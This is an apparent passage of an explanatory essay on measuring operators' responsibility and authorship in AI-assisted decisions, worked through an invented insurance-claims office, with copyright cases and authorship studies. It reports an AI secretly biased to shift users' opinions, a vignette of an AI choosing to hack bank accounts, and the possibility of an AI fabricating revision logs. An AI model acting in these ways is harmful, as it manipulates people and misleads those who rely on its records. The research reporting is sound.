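Counting overrides works only when the system makes a recommendation that the operator can change. Some systems give a risk score or a warning and leave the decision to a person, so there is nothing to override. Douer and Meyer's responsibility measure covers these systems too, because it depends on how well someone could predict the final decision from the system's output.

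### Entropy and the human share

If the system's output always determines the final decision, the operator has contributed nothing to it. The harder it is to predict the decision from the output, the larger the operator's share of the influence on it.

To put a number on this, Douer and Meyer use entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Entropy starts from how surprising each outcome is. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p), measured in bits. Heads on a fair coin has a surprise of 1 bit, a one-in-four outcome has 2 bits, a one-in-eight outcome has 3, and a certain outcome has none. Entropy, written H, is the average surprise, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

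H = the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all outcomes

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a decision that goes the same way 97% of the time has an entropy of 0.194 bits. This is the average surprise of the common outcome (0.044 bits) and the rare one (5.06 bits), weighted by how often each occurs, or 0.97 × 0.044 + 0.03 × 5.06.

Let Y be the system's output and Z the final action. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action for someone who knows only how often each action occurs. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once that person also knows the system's output. The human share is the part that remains:

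Resp = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

It is 0 if the output completely determines the action, and 1 if the output says nothing about the action. The assessor's week gives these figures:

| The system recommends | She accepts | She refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 776 | 24 | 800 |
| Refuse | 6 | 194 | 200 |
| Total | 782 | 218 | 1,000 |

Overall, 78.2% of claims succeed, so her decisions have an entropy of 0.757 bits. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict her decision with 97% confidence, whichever way the recommendation went, which leaves 0.194 bits. Her share is 0.194 / 0.757, or about 0.26.

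Her share is 0.26 even though she changed only 3% of the files. Rare outcomes are very surprising, so a few changes add a lot to the entropy. The share also depends on the mix of files. If the system recommended acceptance and refusal equally often, the same 3% override rate would give her a share of 0.19. One week is also a small sample. With 30 changes in 1,000 files, her long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.33.

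Douer and Meyer can attribute the remaining uncertainty to the human only because they assume the combined system has no noise of its own. If the assessor approved everything and a software fault then reversed 30 decisions at random, the formula would still give her a score of 0.26. They also assume the pattern stays stable during data collection, so an assessor who tires over the day should have separate scores for morning and afternoon.

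The full formula also counts everything the system computed as part of Y, including its confidence in each recommendation. If the assessor changes only files that the system marked as doubtful, some of the 0.26 attributed to her is due to the system.

### Why having the last word may count for little

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a weapon that detects objects and classifies each one as a target or not. The operator sees the classification, makes her own observation and decides whether to fire. She can overrule the system in either direction.

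The result depends mainly on how well each of them can tell targets from other objects. Douer and Meyer measure this by the distance, in standard deviations, between the average readings for targets and for other objects. At a distance of one, the two groups overlap a lot and the observer makes many mistakes, while at three, mistakes are rare. In their main calculation, 20% of the objects are targets.

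The operator's share of responsibility falls below 20% when the system discriminates more than twice as well as she does, and is close to zero when it discriminates more than three times as well. When the two are equally good, her share is 40% to 60% if both are accurate and 60% to 80% if both are poor. She is almost fully responsible only when the system discriminates less than a third as well as she does.

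These shares are for an ideal operator, who knows how good the system is and combines its classification optimally with her own observation. When the system is much better than she is, she follows it because its evidence usually outweighs hers. A low share can therefore result from good judgement, although it still means that her presence changes little.

The operator's share rises when she and the system's designers have different preferences. In one case, the system was three times as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects. Her share was below 10% when both were about equally cautious, but rose to between 40% and 50% when one required more than ten times as much evidence as the other before treating an object as a target. The same could happen at the insurer if the supplier set the system to avoid paying invalid claims, while the assessor worried more about refusing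 valid ones. She would then have good reason to overrule the system even if it judged the facts better than she did.

The model gives the same share whether the weapon waits for the operator's approval or fires unless she stops it. This is a weakness because the model leaves out time, and a real operator who has two seconds to object will often let the action go ahead.

Douer and Meyer conclude that a rule requiring a human in the loop doesn't ensure that the human has much effect. In their view, people contribute significantly when they have their own sources of information or are better at choosing what to do. The insurer could therefore have the assessor phone customers in doubtful cases to get facts the system didn't have.

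### The laboratory test

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes two experiments at Tel Aviv University that tested whether people behave as the model predicts. In the first, 60 students played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared on the screen as a rectangle, and defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped, so a student could never be sure. A classification system also showed a red signal for "defective" or a green one for "intact". Students won a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

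Half the students had rectangles that were fairly easy to tell apart, and half had harder ones. Every student worked with an accurate system, which was right about 87% of the time, and a poor one, which was right about 69%. They judged 100 items with each system, and the first 50 were mainly for practice.

In the second experiment, 30 students who were given the harder rectangles used two accurate systems. One was set to the same priorities as the students. The other caught almost every defect but also gave a red signal for 65% of intact items.

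| Students' task | System | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Easier | Accurate | 47% | 60% |
| Harder | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Harder | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Harder (second experiment) | Accurate, same priorities | 12% | 43% |
| Harder (second experiment) | Accurate, different priorities | 73% | 85% |

The predicted and measured averages have a correlation of 0.98, so they rise and fall together, but they are not always equal. Students with the harder task had nearly four times the predicted share when they used the accurate system. Douer and Meyer found that these students overestimated their own ability and gave the system's signals too little weight. As a result, they discriminated less well with the system's help than the system did alone (2.0 standard deviations against 2.3), and would have made better decisions by simply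 following it.

The students judged their own contribution quite accurately, unlike Yan's participants, who reported a lot of control even when their rules blocked less. One likely reason is that the students saw "correct" or "incorrect" after every decision, while an assessor seldom learns whether she was right. Even so, the students' ratings depended more on how good the system seemed than on how much they had contributed.

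### Three reviewers and what the score misses

The students with the harder task had more influence than they should have, and it made their results worse. The same can happen in a claims office.

Suppose Anna and Ben each review 1,000 files containing the same 50 wrong recommendations. Each turns 24 acceptances into refusals and 6 refusals into acceptances, so both score 0.26. All 30 of Anna's changes correct errors, which leaves 20. Ben picks his 30 files at random. On average, only 1.5 of them contain a wrong recommendation, so he leaves 48.5 errors and adds 28.5, for a total of about 77.

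The formula counts Ben's noise as contribution, just as it does Anna's judgement, because it takes no account of which decisions were right. An assessor who tossed a coin for every file would score 1, while a perfect assessor, who corrected all 50 errors and changed nothing else, would score 0.37. Someone who reversed every recommendation would score 0, because anyone who knew the recommendation could predict the decision.

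To distinguish Anna from Ben, the insurer needs an expert to re-examine only the 30 files that each of them changed, which takes 22.5 hours per person at the old rate of 45 minutes a file. Each person's other 970 files went out as the system recommended, so they would have been the same without any review.

Carla is harder to assess. She reviews 1,000 files in a week when every recommendation is right. She reads them properly, finds nothing to correct and scores 0, the same as someone who signed them all unread. Yet when the insurer gave her files with 20 planted errors, she caught 16. She could intervene if the system began to fail, but only a test with known errors can show this.

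The score therefore measures how much an operator influenced the decisions in a given period. It doesn't show whether the influence was good, whether it followed her reasons (the tracking condition), or what she would do in different circumstances.

### Influence on a single file

A customer who has been refused wants to know how much that decision depended on the assessor, which an average over 1,000 files can't show. One alternative is counterfactual pivotality. An action is pivotal if changing it alone would have changed the outcome. The person's responsibility is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make their action pivotal.

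Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* illustrates the idea with an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters' votes decides the result, so each supporter has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before one supporter's vote could decide the result, so each supporter has a responsibility of 1/6.

Calculating this score requires only the rules of the decision and what each person did. But because the assessor has the final say on every file, she scores 1 on each, whether she studied it for half an hour or signed it in four seconds. The score shows that she could have changed the outcome by clicking a different button, but not whether she had any way of knowing she should.

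Chockler and Halpern therefore add a measure of blame, which takes account of what the person knew. In *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, Chockler (2016) explains it with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Since none of them knows who has it, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, an assessor who knows that 5% of refusals are wrong and signs one unread has a degree of blame of 1/20 for a wrong refusal. Over 200 refusals, this adds up to the 10 wrong letters.

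Pivotality can also miss differences between people who share a decision. Suppose a refusal goes out only if the assessor approves it together with either her manager or a fraud specialist, and all three approve. For each person, the smallest group that includes them and could have issued the refusal has two members, so a score based on group size gives everyone 1/2. But the assessor belongs to both of these two-person groups, while the others belong to one each. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) makes this objection and proposes a value that takes every such group into account. It builds on the Shapley value, which averages each person's contribution over all the orders in which people could join. In this example, the Shapley value is 2/3 for the assessor and 1/6 for each of the others.

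Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, approach single events differently. They begin with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after staff failed to act on a warning from its systems, and whose chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether people should always have to resign for ignoring a warning that turns out to be right, since many warning systems often give false alarms.

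They propose two measures. The first, the human's share in forming the information, compares three estimates of the probability of danger: one from the system's warning alone, one from the person's observation alone, and one from both. If the combined estimate is close to the person's own, most of the information came from her. The second, the reasonableness of the action, compares the expected value of what she did with that of the best available choice.

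In a worked example, a system warns of danger and a person ignores it. The probability of danger is 72% based on the warning alone and 1% based on her own observation. The best combination of the two is 8%, much closer to her figure, so her share in forming the information is 79%. At 8%, ignoring the warning has the higher expected value and is 100% reasonable, although she was unlucky and the danger was real.

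This would be fairer than judging someone by the result alone. But it requires probabilities and payoffs that nobody has measured for an ordinary insurance claim. It also treats the person's observation as separate from the system's, which is wrong if both relied on the same plumber's report.

Another problem with the reasonableness score is that it depends on the units of the payoffs. In a close case that Douer and Meyer describe, the slightly worse choice scores 78%. Recording the payoffs in pence instead of pounds would multiply them all by 100, and the same choice would score almost zero.

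### Comparing the outcome with another way of working

None of these scores shows whether a customer would have been better off under a different arrangement. A structural causal model can address this with a set of equations that describe how each part of a process affects the others, so that one can change a part and calculate the effects. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) defines the blameworthiness of a policy as the increase in the probability of a bad outcome compared with some alternative policy, or 0 if the probability doesn't increase. It also allows a discount when the policy saves time or money.

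Signing everything unread leaves 50 errors in 1,000 files. Ben's review leaves 77, which is 27 more, so his blameworthiness is 0.027. Anna's is 0 because she reduces the number of errors. Carla's is also 0, and so is the blameworthiness of someone who doesn't look at the files. The measure picks out harmful influence but doesn't register helpful influence, so the insurer should keep the negative numbers too, instead of setting them to 0.

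The conclusion depends on the choice of comparison. If the assessor would have made only 10 errors per 1,000 files when she had 45 minutes for each, Anna's 20 errors look like a drawback of the new system.

Qi and colleagues also sort individual errors. An error is inevitable if a human working alone would have made it too, and avoidable otherwise. They tested this on 5,863 chest X-rays, using an AI that diagnosed pneumonia and passed uncertain cases to a second, stronger AI model that stood in for a doctor. Of the 158 errors they report, 73 were avoidable because the second model would have diagnosed the case correctly but never received it. Another 83 were inevitable errors in cases that the first AI did not pass on. The other 2 were in cases passed to the second model.

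The simulation shows how a person can be present in a process and have almost no chance to affect its mistakes. But it provides little evidence of how real doctors behave. The method assumes that a reviewer who receives a case judges it as well as she would on her own, but the experiments on automation bias suggest otherwise. The claims assessor receives every file with the system's recommendation attached and has 2.25 minutes to decide, so she may miss errors she would have avoided working alone.

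Another example from Qi and colleagues shows how much the blameworthiness score depends on what counts as correct. They replaced one of two human essay markers with GPT-4, an OpenAI model. The combined marks had an agreement score of 0.478 with the original human marks, where 1 is perfect agreement, so they set the blameworthiness at 0.522. This treats the original marks as right in every case, so even a fairer mark from GPT-4 would count against the new arrangement.

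### Assigning work to operators at random

For claims, the log already shows what would have happened if nobody had reviewed the recommendations. Other work leaves no such record. For example, when an operator directs a coding agent through a long task, nobody knows what the agent would have produced with a different operator directing it.

An employer could assign tasks to operators at random to test whether the choice of operator affects the results. Software should draw the operator's name before anyone has seen the task, and staff shouldn't swap tasks afterwards. Everyone should use the same version of the system and get the same amount of time. If the results differ between operators by more than chance would explain, the choice of operator matters. Without random assignment, the best operators may get the hardest tasks, which would make a comparison of their results misleading.

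The insurer could do this with Anna and a colleague who signs everything unread. It would first have to choose what to compare:

- **Acceptance rates** are easy to obtain, but Anna accepts 78.2% of claims and her colleague 80%. The insurer would need about 8,000 files from each, or eight weeks' work, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.
- **Error rates** differ more, at 2% for Anna and 5% for her colleague, so about 600 files each would be enough. But an expert would have to re-examine all 1,200, which would take 900 hours.

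Nobody should lose a valid claim because of an experiment, so the insurer in such a trial could hold each refusal until the expert has checked it.

Finding no difference between two operators doesn't prove that review is useless. Two assessors who each caught 45 of the 50 errors would produce almost the same results, and both would be doing a lot of good. To see the effect of review, the insurer has to compare their decisions with the system's original recommendations. A difference doesn't prove good judgement either, since Anna and Ben would also differ.

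The measures give very different accounts of the same three people:

| Measure | Anna | Ben | Carla | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human share of the uncertainty | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0 | Many logged decisions under stable conditions |
| Pivotality on each file | 1 | 1 | 1 | The rules on who can change the decision |
| Blameworthiness, compared with no review | 0 | 0.027 | 0 | The right answer for every changed file |
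| Average errors per 1,000 files, compared with a colleague who signs unread | 30 fewer | 27 more | No difference | Randomly assigned files and the right answers |

Only Anna's influence is clearly good, and no row shows that Carla could catch errors.

### How people judge who caused the harm

Managers, customers and juries won't usually calculate the operator's causal influence. They will form an impression of who caused the harm, and it may differ greatly from any measured share.

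Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied an Israeli cheese factory where an alert tells the operator that a milk container is empty and needs cleaning. About once a month, a faulty sensor gives a false alert for one of the 30 containers. If the operator then starts the cleaning cycle, detergent ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. Leaving the control room to check a container that is empty costs 750 shekels. Because 99.975% of the alerts are correct, the operator does best to obey every one, even when he doubts it. If he does, his actions depend entirely on the alerts, so his share of the causal influence is 0.

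The researchers described a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk, then asked five members of staff who was responsible. The control-room operator assigned little responsibility to the operator in the story, but the shift supervisor, quality manager, chief financial officer and a production worker all assigned him a great deal.

Five people are too few to show how common this reaction is, but their criticism had some merit. The supervisor pointed out that the operator could have called him. The calculation considered only whether to clean the container or go and look, so a share of 0 is correct only for those choices. By the calculation's own figures, obeying an alert that the operator doubts has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, so a quick call would have been worth making if it cost less than that and could settle the matter.

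*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) found that people often judged the AI to be more of a cause of harm than its user. British and American participants read about a user and an AI system that stole money by hacking bank accounts, then rated how far each had caused the loss, from 0 to 100. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the AI scored 79.5 and the user 50.9. When the user had told the AI to hack, the user scored 82 and the AI 62.2.

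The ratings also changed when the person and the AI swapped roles. When an AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack, the person scored over 90, compared with 79.5 for an AI that made the same choice. In another version, the user again asked only for money, but the story described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The user's score fell from 50.9 to 25.0.

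These are opinions about an invented crime, so they show how people perceive causes but can't establish how much influence a real operator had. They suggest that an insurer's description of its system could affect whom people blame for a wrong refusal. A customer who is told "our assessor reviewed your claim" may blame the assessor more than a customer who is told about a recommendation system and an automated letter-writer, even if the assessor spent the same four seconds on both files.

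## Judging who is the author of the result

A customer who blames the assessor for a refusal will probably also assume that she wrote the letter explaining it. In the invented claims office, the system drafts all of these letters, and they go out in her name. Whether she is the author depends on whether "author" means the person who decided the wording, the person who understands and endorses the content, or the person who must answer for it.

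When the assessor settled 10 claims a day, she was normally all of these at once. At 200 a day, they can come apart:

| Statement of reasons | Did she determine the wording? | Does she understand and endorse it? | Must she answer for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst pipe: she read the plumber's report and rewrote the system's draft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Storm damage: the system wrote every sentence, and she checked each against the photographs | No | Yes | Yes |
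| Worn carpet: she dictated a paragraph about a depreciation formula she doesn't follow | Yes | No | Yes |
| Theft: she signed the system's draft after four seconds | No | No | Yes |

She must answer for all four because they carry her name. A colleague who reads the storm letter and agrees with every sentence also endorses it, but doesn't have to answer to the customer for it.

### Control over expression in US copyright law

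Copyright cases show how much direction officials expect from a person before they treat a result as that person's own expression. This is relevant even when the copyright is of little use to its owner, as with an insurer's refusal letter.

US copyright protects expression, not ideas. "Refuse politely and cite the policy" is an idea, while the sentences that carry it out are expression. The US Copyright Office applied this distinction to AI in a January 2025 report. According to the National Law Review's *OUTPUT v. INPUT*, the Office concluded that prompting a generally available tool is unlikely, by itself, to make someone the author of the output. The system determines many of the final details, and the same prompt can produce very different results. Rewriting a prompt many times doesn't necessarily help, because copyright doesn't reward effort.

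A person can still protect their own contributions, such as text they wrote, changes they made to the output, or a creative arrangement of it. The Office had already taken this approach in 2023 with *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel with pictures from the image generator Midjourney. It kept the registration for the author's text and her arrangement of words and pictures, but excluded the individual pictures.

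The best-known court case concerns a picture that supposedly had no human author. In 2018 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register an image of train tracks leading into a tunnel, and named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its creator. As PetaPixel's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear AI Image Copyright Case* (2026) recounts, the Copyright Office refused, and a federal judge and then an appeals court upheld the refusal. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, so the appeals court's ruling in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that copyright requires a human author stands.

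The Thaler case settles little for people who use AI as a tool. The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little* points out that Thaler wanted the machine recognized as the author and never claimed to have made the picture with its help. The appeals court expressly declined to decide how much human control would be enough for copyright.

*Allen v. Perlmutter* concerns whether a person who prompts an image generator is the author of the resulting image. Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won first place at the Colorado State Fair. He entered at least 624 prompts, and each produced a grid of four images. He chose one, had Midjourney generate four variations on it, picked his favourite and retouched it in Photoshop. The US Copyright Office offered to register his own changes if he gave up any claim to the part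 Midjourney had generated, but he declined and sued.

*When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* (Brooks, 2026) reports Allen's argument that his prompts easily meet the legal standard of originality and that using AI is no different from using a camera. He relies on an 1884 case in which the Supreme Court protected a portrait because the photographer had posed the sitter and arranged the costume and light. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) replies that nothing Allen describes about his prompts amounts to such choices. It compares him to an art collector who gives a painter general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one.

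The Office supports this with examples of how loosely Midjourney followed prompts. One user asked for a happy white bunny with low ears in front of a rainbow. In the four resulting pictures, several bunnies had high ears, one was missing an ear and at least one looked unhappy. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green owl-shaped jugs that differed in shape, shade and eye colour.

This brief presents only one side of the dispute. It argues, for example, that nothing in the record suggests the first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the 624th. But Allen may have learned from each result and worded the next prompt better, so his earlier attempts could have shaped the final image. Nobody can check this because he refused to disclose his prompts, saying that revealing them would be like explaining a magic trick.

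The case was still pending on 25 November 2026, when Myers (2026) reported in *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* that both sides had asked the judge to decide it without a trial. The Office also notes that the case doesn't concern newer models that let people edit a picture step by step in plain English. A ruling against Allen might therefore not apply to someone who uses those models to control individual details.

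Works made with AI can still be copyrighted. The Copyright Office says it has registered thousands of them. In 2025 the creator of Invoke, an image-generation tool, secured copyright in an AI-generated image by showing enough human authorship, according to PC Gamer's *AI-generated images still can't be copyrighted*.

By the Office's reasoning, the assessor determined the wording only where she wrote or revised it herself. Her instruction to be lenient in cases of hardship may change who gets paid, but the system still determines the wording.

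### A more accepting ruling in China

The Beijing Internet Court was more willing to credit the user in *Li v. Liu* (2023). Li had used Stable Diffusion, another image generator, to make a portrait of a young woman, and a blogger had published it without permission. The court held that Li had made an intellectual contribution by choosing and ordering the prompts, setting the parameters and adjusting the results. It ruled that copyright protected the picture and awarded Li 500 yuan.

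Allen also revised his prompts and adjusted settings, so the Beijing court might well have protected his picture. The Copyright Office looks for control over the details of the result, while the Beijing court was satisfied that Li's choices had shaped it.

Chinese courts don't accept every claim, though. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect AI-generated pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair, partly because the designer couldn't show how she had created them. The Decoder reports that a Munich court refused to protect images that were too generic and that nobody had reworked, but left open the possibility of protecting work with substantial human input. Anyone who wants to prove control over the result therefore has good reason to keep the prompts and intermediate versions.

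### Measuring the operator's share of a text

A court has to decide whether copyright protects a work, but a person's share of a text can also be a matter of degree. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) proposes expressing that share as a percentage. The percentage is based on the surprise of a single text, whereas entropy is the average surprise over all possible texts.

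A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text. Multiplying these gives p(y), the probability that the model would produce the whole text y without any human input. The text's information content is:

I(y) = log₂(1/p(y))

The model can also calculate the probability of the same text given the human's input x. This gives I(y|x), the information that remains once the input is known. The human contribution is the share of the information that the input accounts for:

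Contribution = (I(y) − I(y|x)) / I(y)

Suppose one of the assessor's letters carries 600 bits without her instructions and 420 bits given them. Her instructions account for the other 180 bits, which means they made that exact letter 2¹⁸⁰ times more likely. Her contribution is 180/600, or 30%.

Xie and colleagues tested the measure on research abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems, with 2,000 source texts of each kind. They gave AI models either the full text to polish, a summary, a title or, except for poems, just a subject. As expected, the score fell as the human input became less informative. They then had three people compare 1,500 pairs of examples and judge which contained more human contribution. The measure's scores matched their judgments on 95.93% of the pairs. But the two scores in every pair differed by more than 10 percentage points, so this doesn't show how well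 the measure handles close cases.

The score depends on how well the input predicts the text, not on the input's value. Suppose the assessor tells the system to end the letter with a particular string of 30 random letters. Each random letter carries log₂(26), or 4.7 bits, so the string adds 141 bits and brings the letter's total to 741. Her instruction makes the string predictable, so the information her input doesn't account for stays at about 420 bits. Adding this meaningless string therefore raises her contribution to 321/741, or 43%. A long but pointless instruction can score well if the system follows it. If the system ignores it, the instruction adds nothing to the score and may reduce it.

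An important instruction can also get a low score. If the system refuses 20% of claims, the word "refuse" supplies log₂(5), or 2.3 bits, about the choice between accepting and refusing. That is 0.4% of a 600-bit letter, although the refusal matters more to the claimant than anything else in it. Selecting an output also scores low. Allen's 624 grids contained 2,496 images, and choosing one of them supplies at most about 11 bits, even if the choice makes the difference between a prize-winning picture and a dull one.

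The insurer would also have to decide what counts as the assessor's input. If the insurer counted the whole claim file, she would get credit for the plumber's findings and the customer's address. Giving the model the file in both calculations would be fairer, because then only her own instructions could change the result.

Xie and colleagues also offer a version for readers who don't have the human's input. It assumes that the missing input made the text reasonably likely, then estimates the least information a person must have supplied. A claimant's lawyer could apply it to a letter without access to the insurer's records. But it would still measure only how much information the assessor supplied, and she can supply a lot that she doesn't understand, like her paragraph on depreciation.

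### Documenting understanding and endorsement

Michele Loi, a philosopher at the University of Milan, first proposed in 2025 that ethics researchers who use AI document how they produced their work. In the latest version, published in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, Loi (2026) argues that readers used to infer an author's thinking from the text, for example from its replies to objections. AI can now produce the same signs without any person having done the thinking.

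Loi applies the tracing condition to authorship: somebody must understand the text and endorse it as their own contribution. The author's records should let readers answer three questions:

- Where did the author's judgement operate, and where did they depart from what the AI produced?
- How did the work develop, including changes of direction?
- Is there reason to believe that the author understood and endorsed the result?

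The proposed documentation has five parts: a short declaration of how the author used AI, an index, the author's case that the records are adequate, a log of substantial revisions with reasons, and the instructions that guided the drafting. Loi prepared all five for the paper itself, which AI models drafted under Loi's direction.

The paper shows that someone can keep such records, but not that the records prove authorship. Loi acknowledges that this is a single case that has not been independently assessed. AI models also drafted the revision logs and other records, and the archive leaves out the original conversations, though Loi will supply them on request.

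An author, or an AI, could also fabricate a log with a convincing number of corrections. Loi thinks this is less dangerous if readers have different ideas of authorship, because no single fabrication would satisfy them all. That seems optimistic, since a long enough fabricated log could include evidence to satisfy each of them. Answers the author gives in person, without AI, would be harder to fake.

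Loi admits to approving one passage on Jean-Paul Sartre without the specialist knowledge to defend it against an expert. Understanding comes in degrees, and Loi leaves open how much an author needs. The assessor might be able to explain a refusal to the customer but not to the customer's lawyer. For a routine letter, she may only need to be able to name the decisive fact, say which clause applies and recognise what would change her conclusion.

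People may also be dishonest about how much AI contributed. Loi argues that they have the most reason to understate AI's role in their most important work, because disclosure can damage their reputation. The assessor may face similar pressure if her employer advertises personal review.

In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2024) ran two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which people produced short personal texts with AI. Participants generally didn't feel that they owned or had authored the AI-generated text, but they often didn't credit the AI publicly. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text, but personalising the AI's style to them did not remove the gap between how they felt about authorship and how they credited it. These were small studies of low-stakes writing, so the results may differ at work, where employers often have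 rules on disclosure.

Joshi and Vogel later found, in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, that people felt more ownership of AI-written stories when they had to write longer prompts. Participants' comments suggest that they thought harder about the plot. Thinking harder is a good reason to feel more ownership, but an assessor who pastes in a page of standard instructions may feel some of the same ownership without having thought any harder about the work.

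### When the draft changes the operator's opinion

An operator may sincerely endorse a text because the AI that drafted it changed their mind. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers had secretly set the assistant to favour one side.

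Another 500 people judged the opinions in the finished posts. Participants with a biased assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue for the side it was biased towards. In a survey afterwards, their own stated opinions had also shifted towards that side, though by much less.

The difference in the posts could mean only that people accepted convenient sentences they didn't believe. The survey suggests that some also changed their minds, but the researchers asked about opinions straight after the task, so the results don't show how long the change lasted.

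Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found the same effect on other political and social questions in two further experiments with 2,582 people in total (*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*). Most participants didn't notice the bias or its influence on them. Suggestions that appeared while people wrote shifted their attitudes more than similar arguments shown as ordinary text. Warning people about the bias, before or after the task, didn't prevent the shift.

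These experiments concern broad opinions, and an assessor has evidence that should limit how far a draft can sway her. But she reads the system's reasons on every file and has little time to form her own. An employer could adapt the experiment to find out how much the drafts influence her:

1. Choose 40 closed claims on which experienced assessors disagree.
2. Prepare two equally well-written drafts for each, one arguing for refusal and one for payment. Neither should misstate the evidence.
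3. Give her one draft per claim, chosen at random so that she sees 20 of each kind, and have her decide the claim and explain why. Tell her beforehand that some drafts in the exercise may argue for the wrong side.

Suppose she refuses 16 of the 20 claims with a refusal draft and 7 of the 20 with a payment draft. If the drafts had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about once in 100 tests. Her endorsement would then depend heavily on which draft she received, even though she could give sensible reasons each time.

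An operator can change her mind because of the system without losing agency. The system may point out a clause she had forgotten, as a good colleague would. Her opinion is still her own if she can say which fact persuaded her and would have rejected the argument without it. If she can only repeat the draft's conclusion, her endorsement is much weaker evidence of authorship.

### Answerable authorship

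The people who chose the system's aims may have influenced a letter more than the assessor or the draft did. In *The Decision No One Authored*, Walton (2026) argues that a person can have full control over a system's recommendations and still not author the decision, because nobody judged the aims and standards behind it. The paper is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Walton discloses that he founded a company that builds AI systems for small businesses.

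Walton's main example is a recruiter who receives a ranked list of applicants from a system that predicts "high performers". She can override every ranking and would defend the system if someone asked. But the definition of a high performer came with the software, and nobody at the firm decided whether it suited this job. Walton thinks blaming her for the result would be close to scapegoating.

He uses "authorship" for answerable judgement at five points. A doctor who uses AI to draft patient notes satisfies all of them in his account. The claims office might look quite different:

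| Point of judgement | Walton's doctor | The assessor's refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Ends | An accurate record for the patient's care | The manager set a target of 200 files a day but never said how to weigh speed against fairness |
| Standards | The medical profession's rules for records | The supplier's default rules for when evidence is too weak |
| Verification | She compares the draft with what happened in the room | She opens the evidence for some files |
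| Acceptance | Nothing enters the record until she signs | Nothing goes out until she signs, but she signs some files within seconds |
| Final form | She answers for the finished note | Her name is on the letter, but she may be unable to explain it |

Walton says the doctor adopted her profession's existing standards when she entered a practice that holds her to them. Somebody else can therefore set the ends and standards long before the operator starts work, but verifying the result, accepting it and answering for its final form require fresh judgement in each case.

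In Walton's view, meaningful human control takes the aims and standards as given. A defender could reply that tracking already requires a system to follow the relevant moral reasons, so a system with a biased definition of merit would fail. Walton answers that somebody still has to decide which reasons are relevant. He also imagines a system that ranks support requests by a definition everyone accepts. The system tracks the right reasons, but its operator may never have judged how reliable a prediction must be before she acts on it.

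The distinction between adopting a standard and inheriting it will be hard to apply. The recruiter could say that she adopted the firm's standards when she took the job, just as the doctor adopted her profession's. Walton would reply that the firm never considered the definition. But if a manager had spent ten minutes reading the supplier's description and approved it, the answer would be much less clear. Walton treats authorship as a matter of degree and gives no threshold. He supports his claim that all five points are necessary with argument and invented cases, and he reports no experiment on whether people who meet them make better decisions or give better explanations.

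The list still helps an auditor question the right people. The auditor could ask the manager what a refusal is supposed to achieve, who chose the standard of evidence, and when anyone last reconsidered it. If the only answer is that the software came that way, the assessor can't fix the problem by reading more carefully.

### Directors, architects and editors

We credit film directors, architects and editors for work that other people carry out. It would therefore be unfair to deny the assessor authorship just because the system typed her letters.

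Walton agrees that authorship doesn't require execution, and so do US courts. The Copyright Office's brief in the Allen case cites the case of a man who assembled maps and had a printing firm combine them. In 1991 a court held that he could be the author because he had directed the work in specific detail and the printer hadn't changed its substance. But courts rejected claims by a woman who told programmers what her company's software should do, and by a builder who supplied a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings. In both cases, other people had turned the claimant's general wishes into detailed work.

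The professions in the objection also differ from each other. An architect's plans determine most of what a builder will build. Actors make many choices, but a director can watch each take, ask for another and decide what stays in the film. An editor may greatly improve a book, but we credit them as its editor and the writer as its author. These examples show that directing can be a form of authorship, but not that everyone who directs or approves something is its author.

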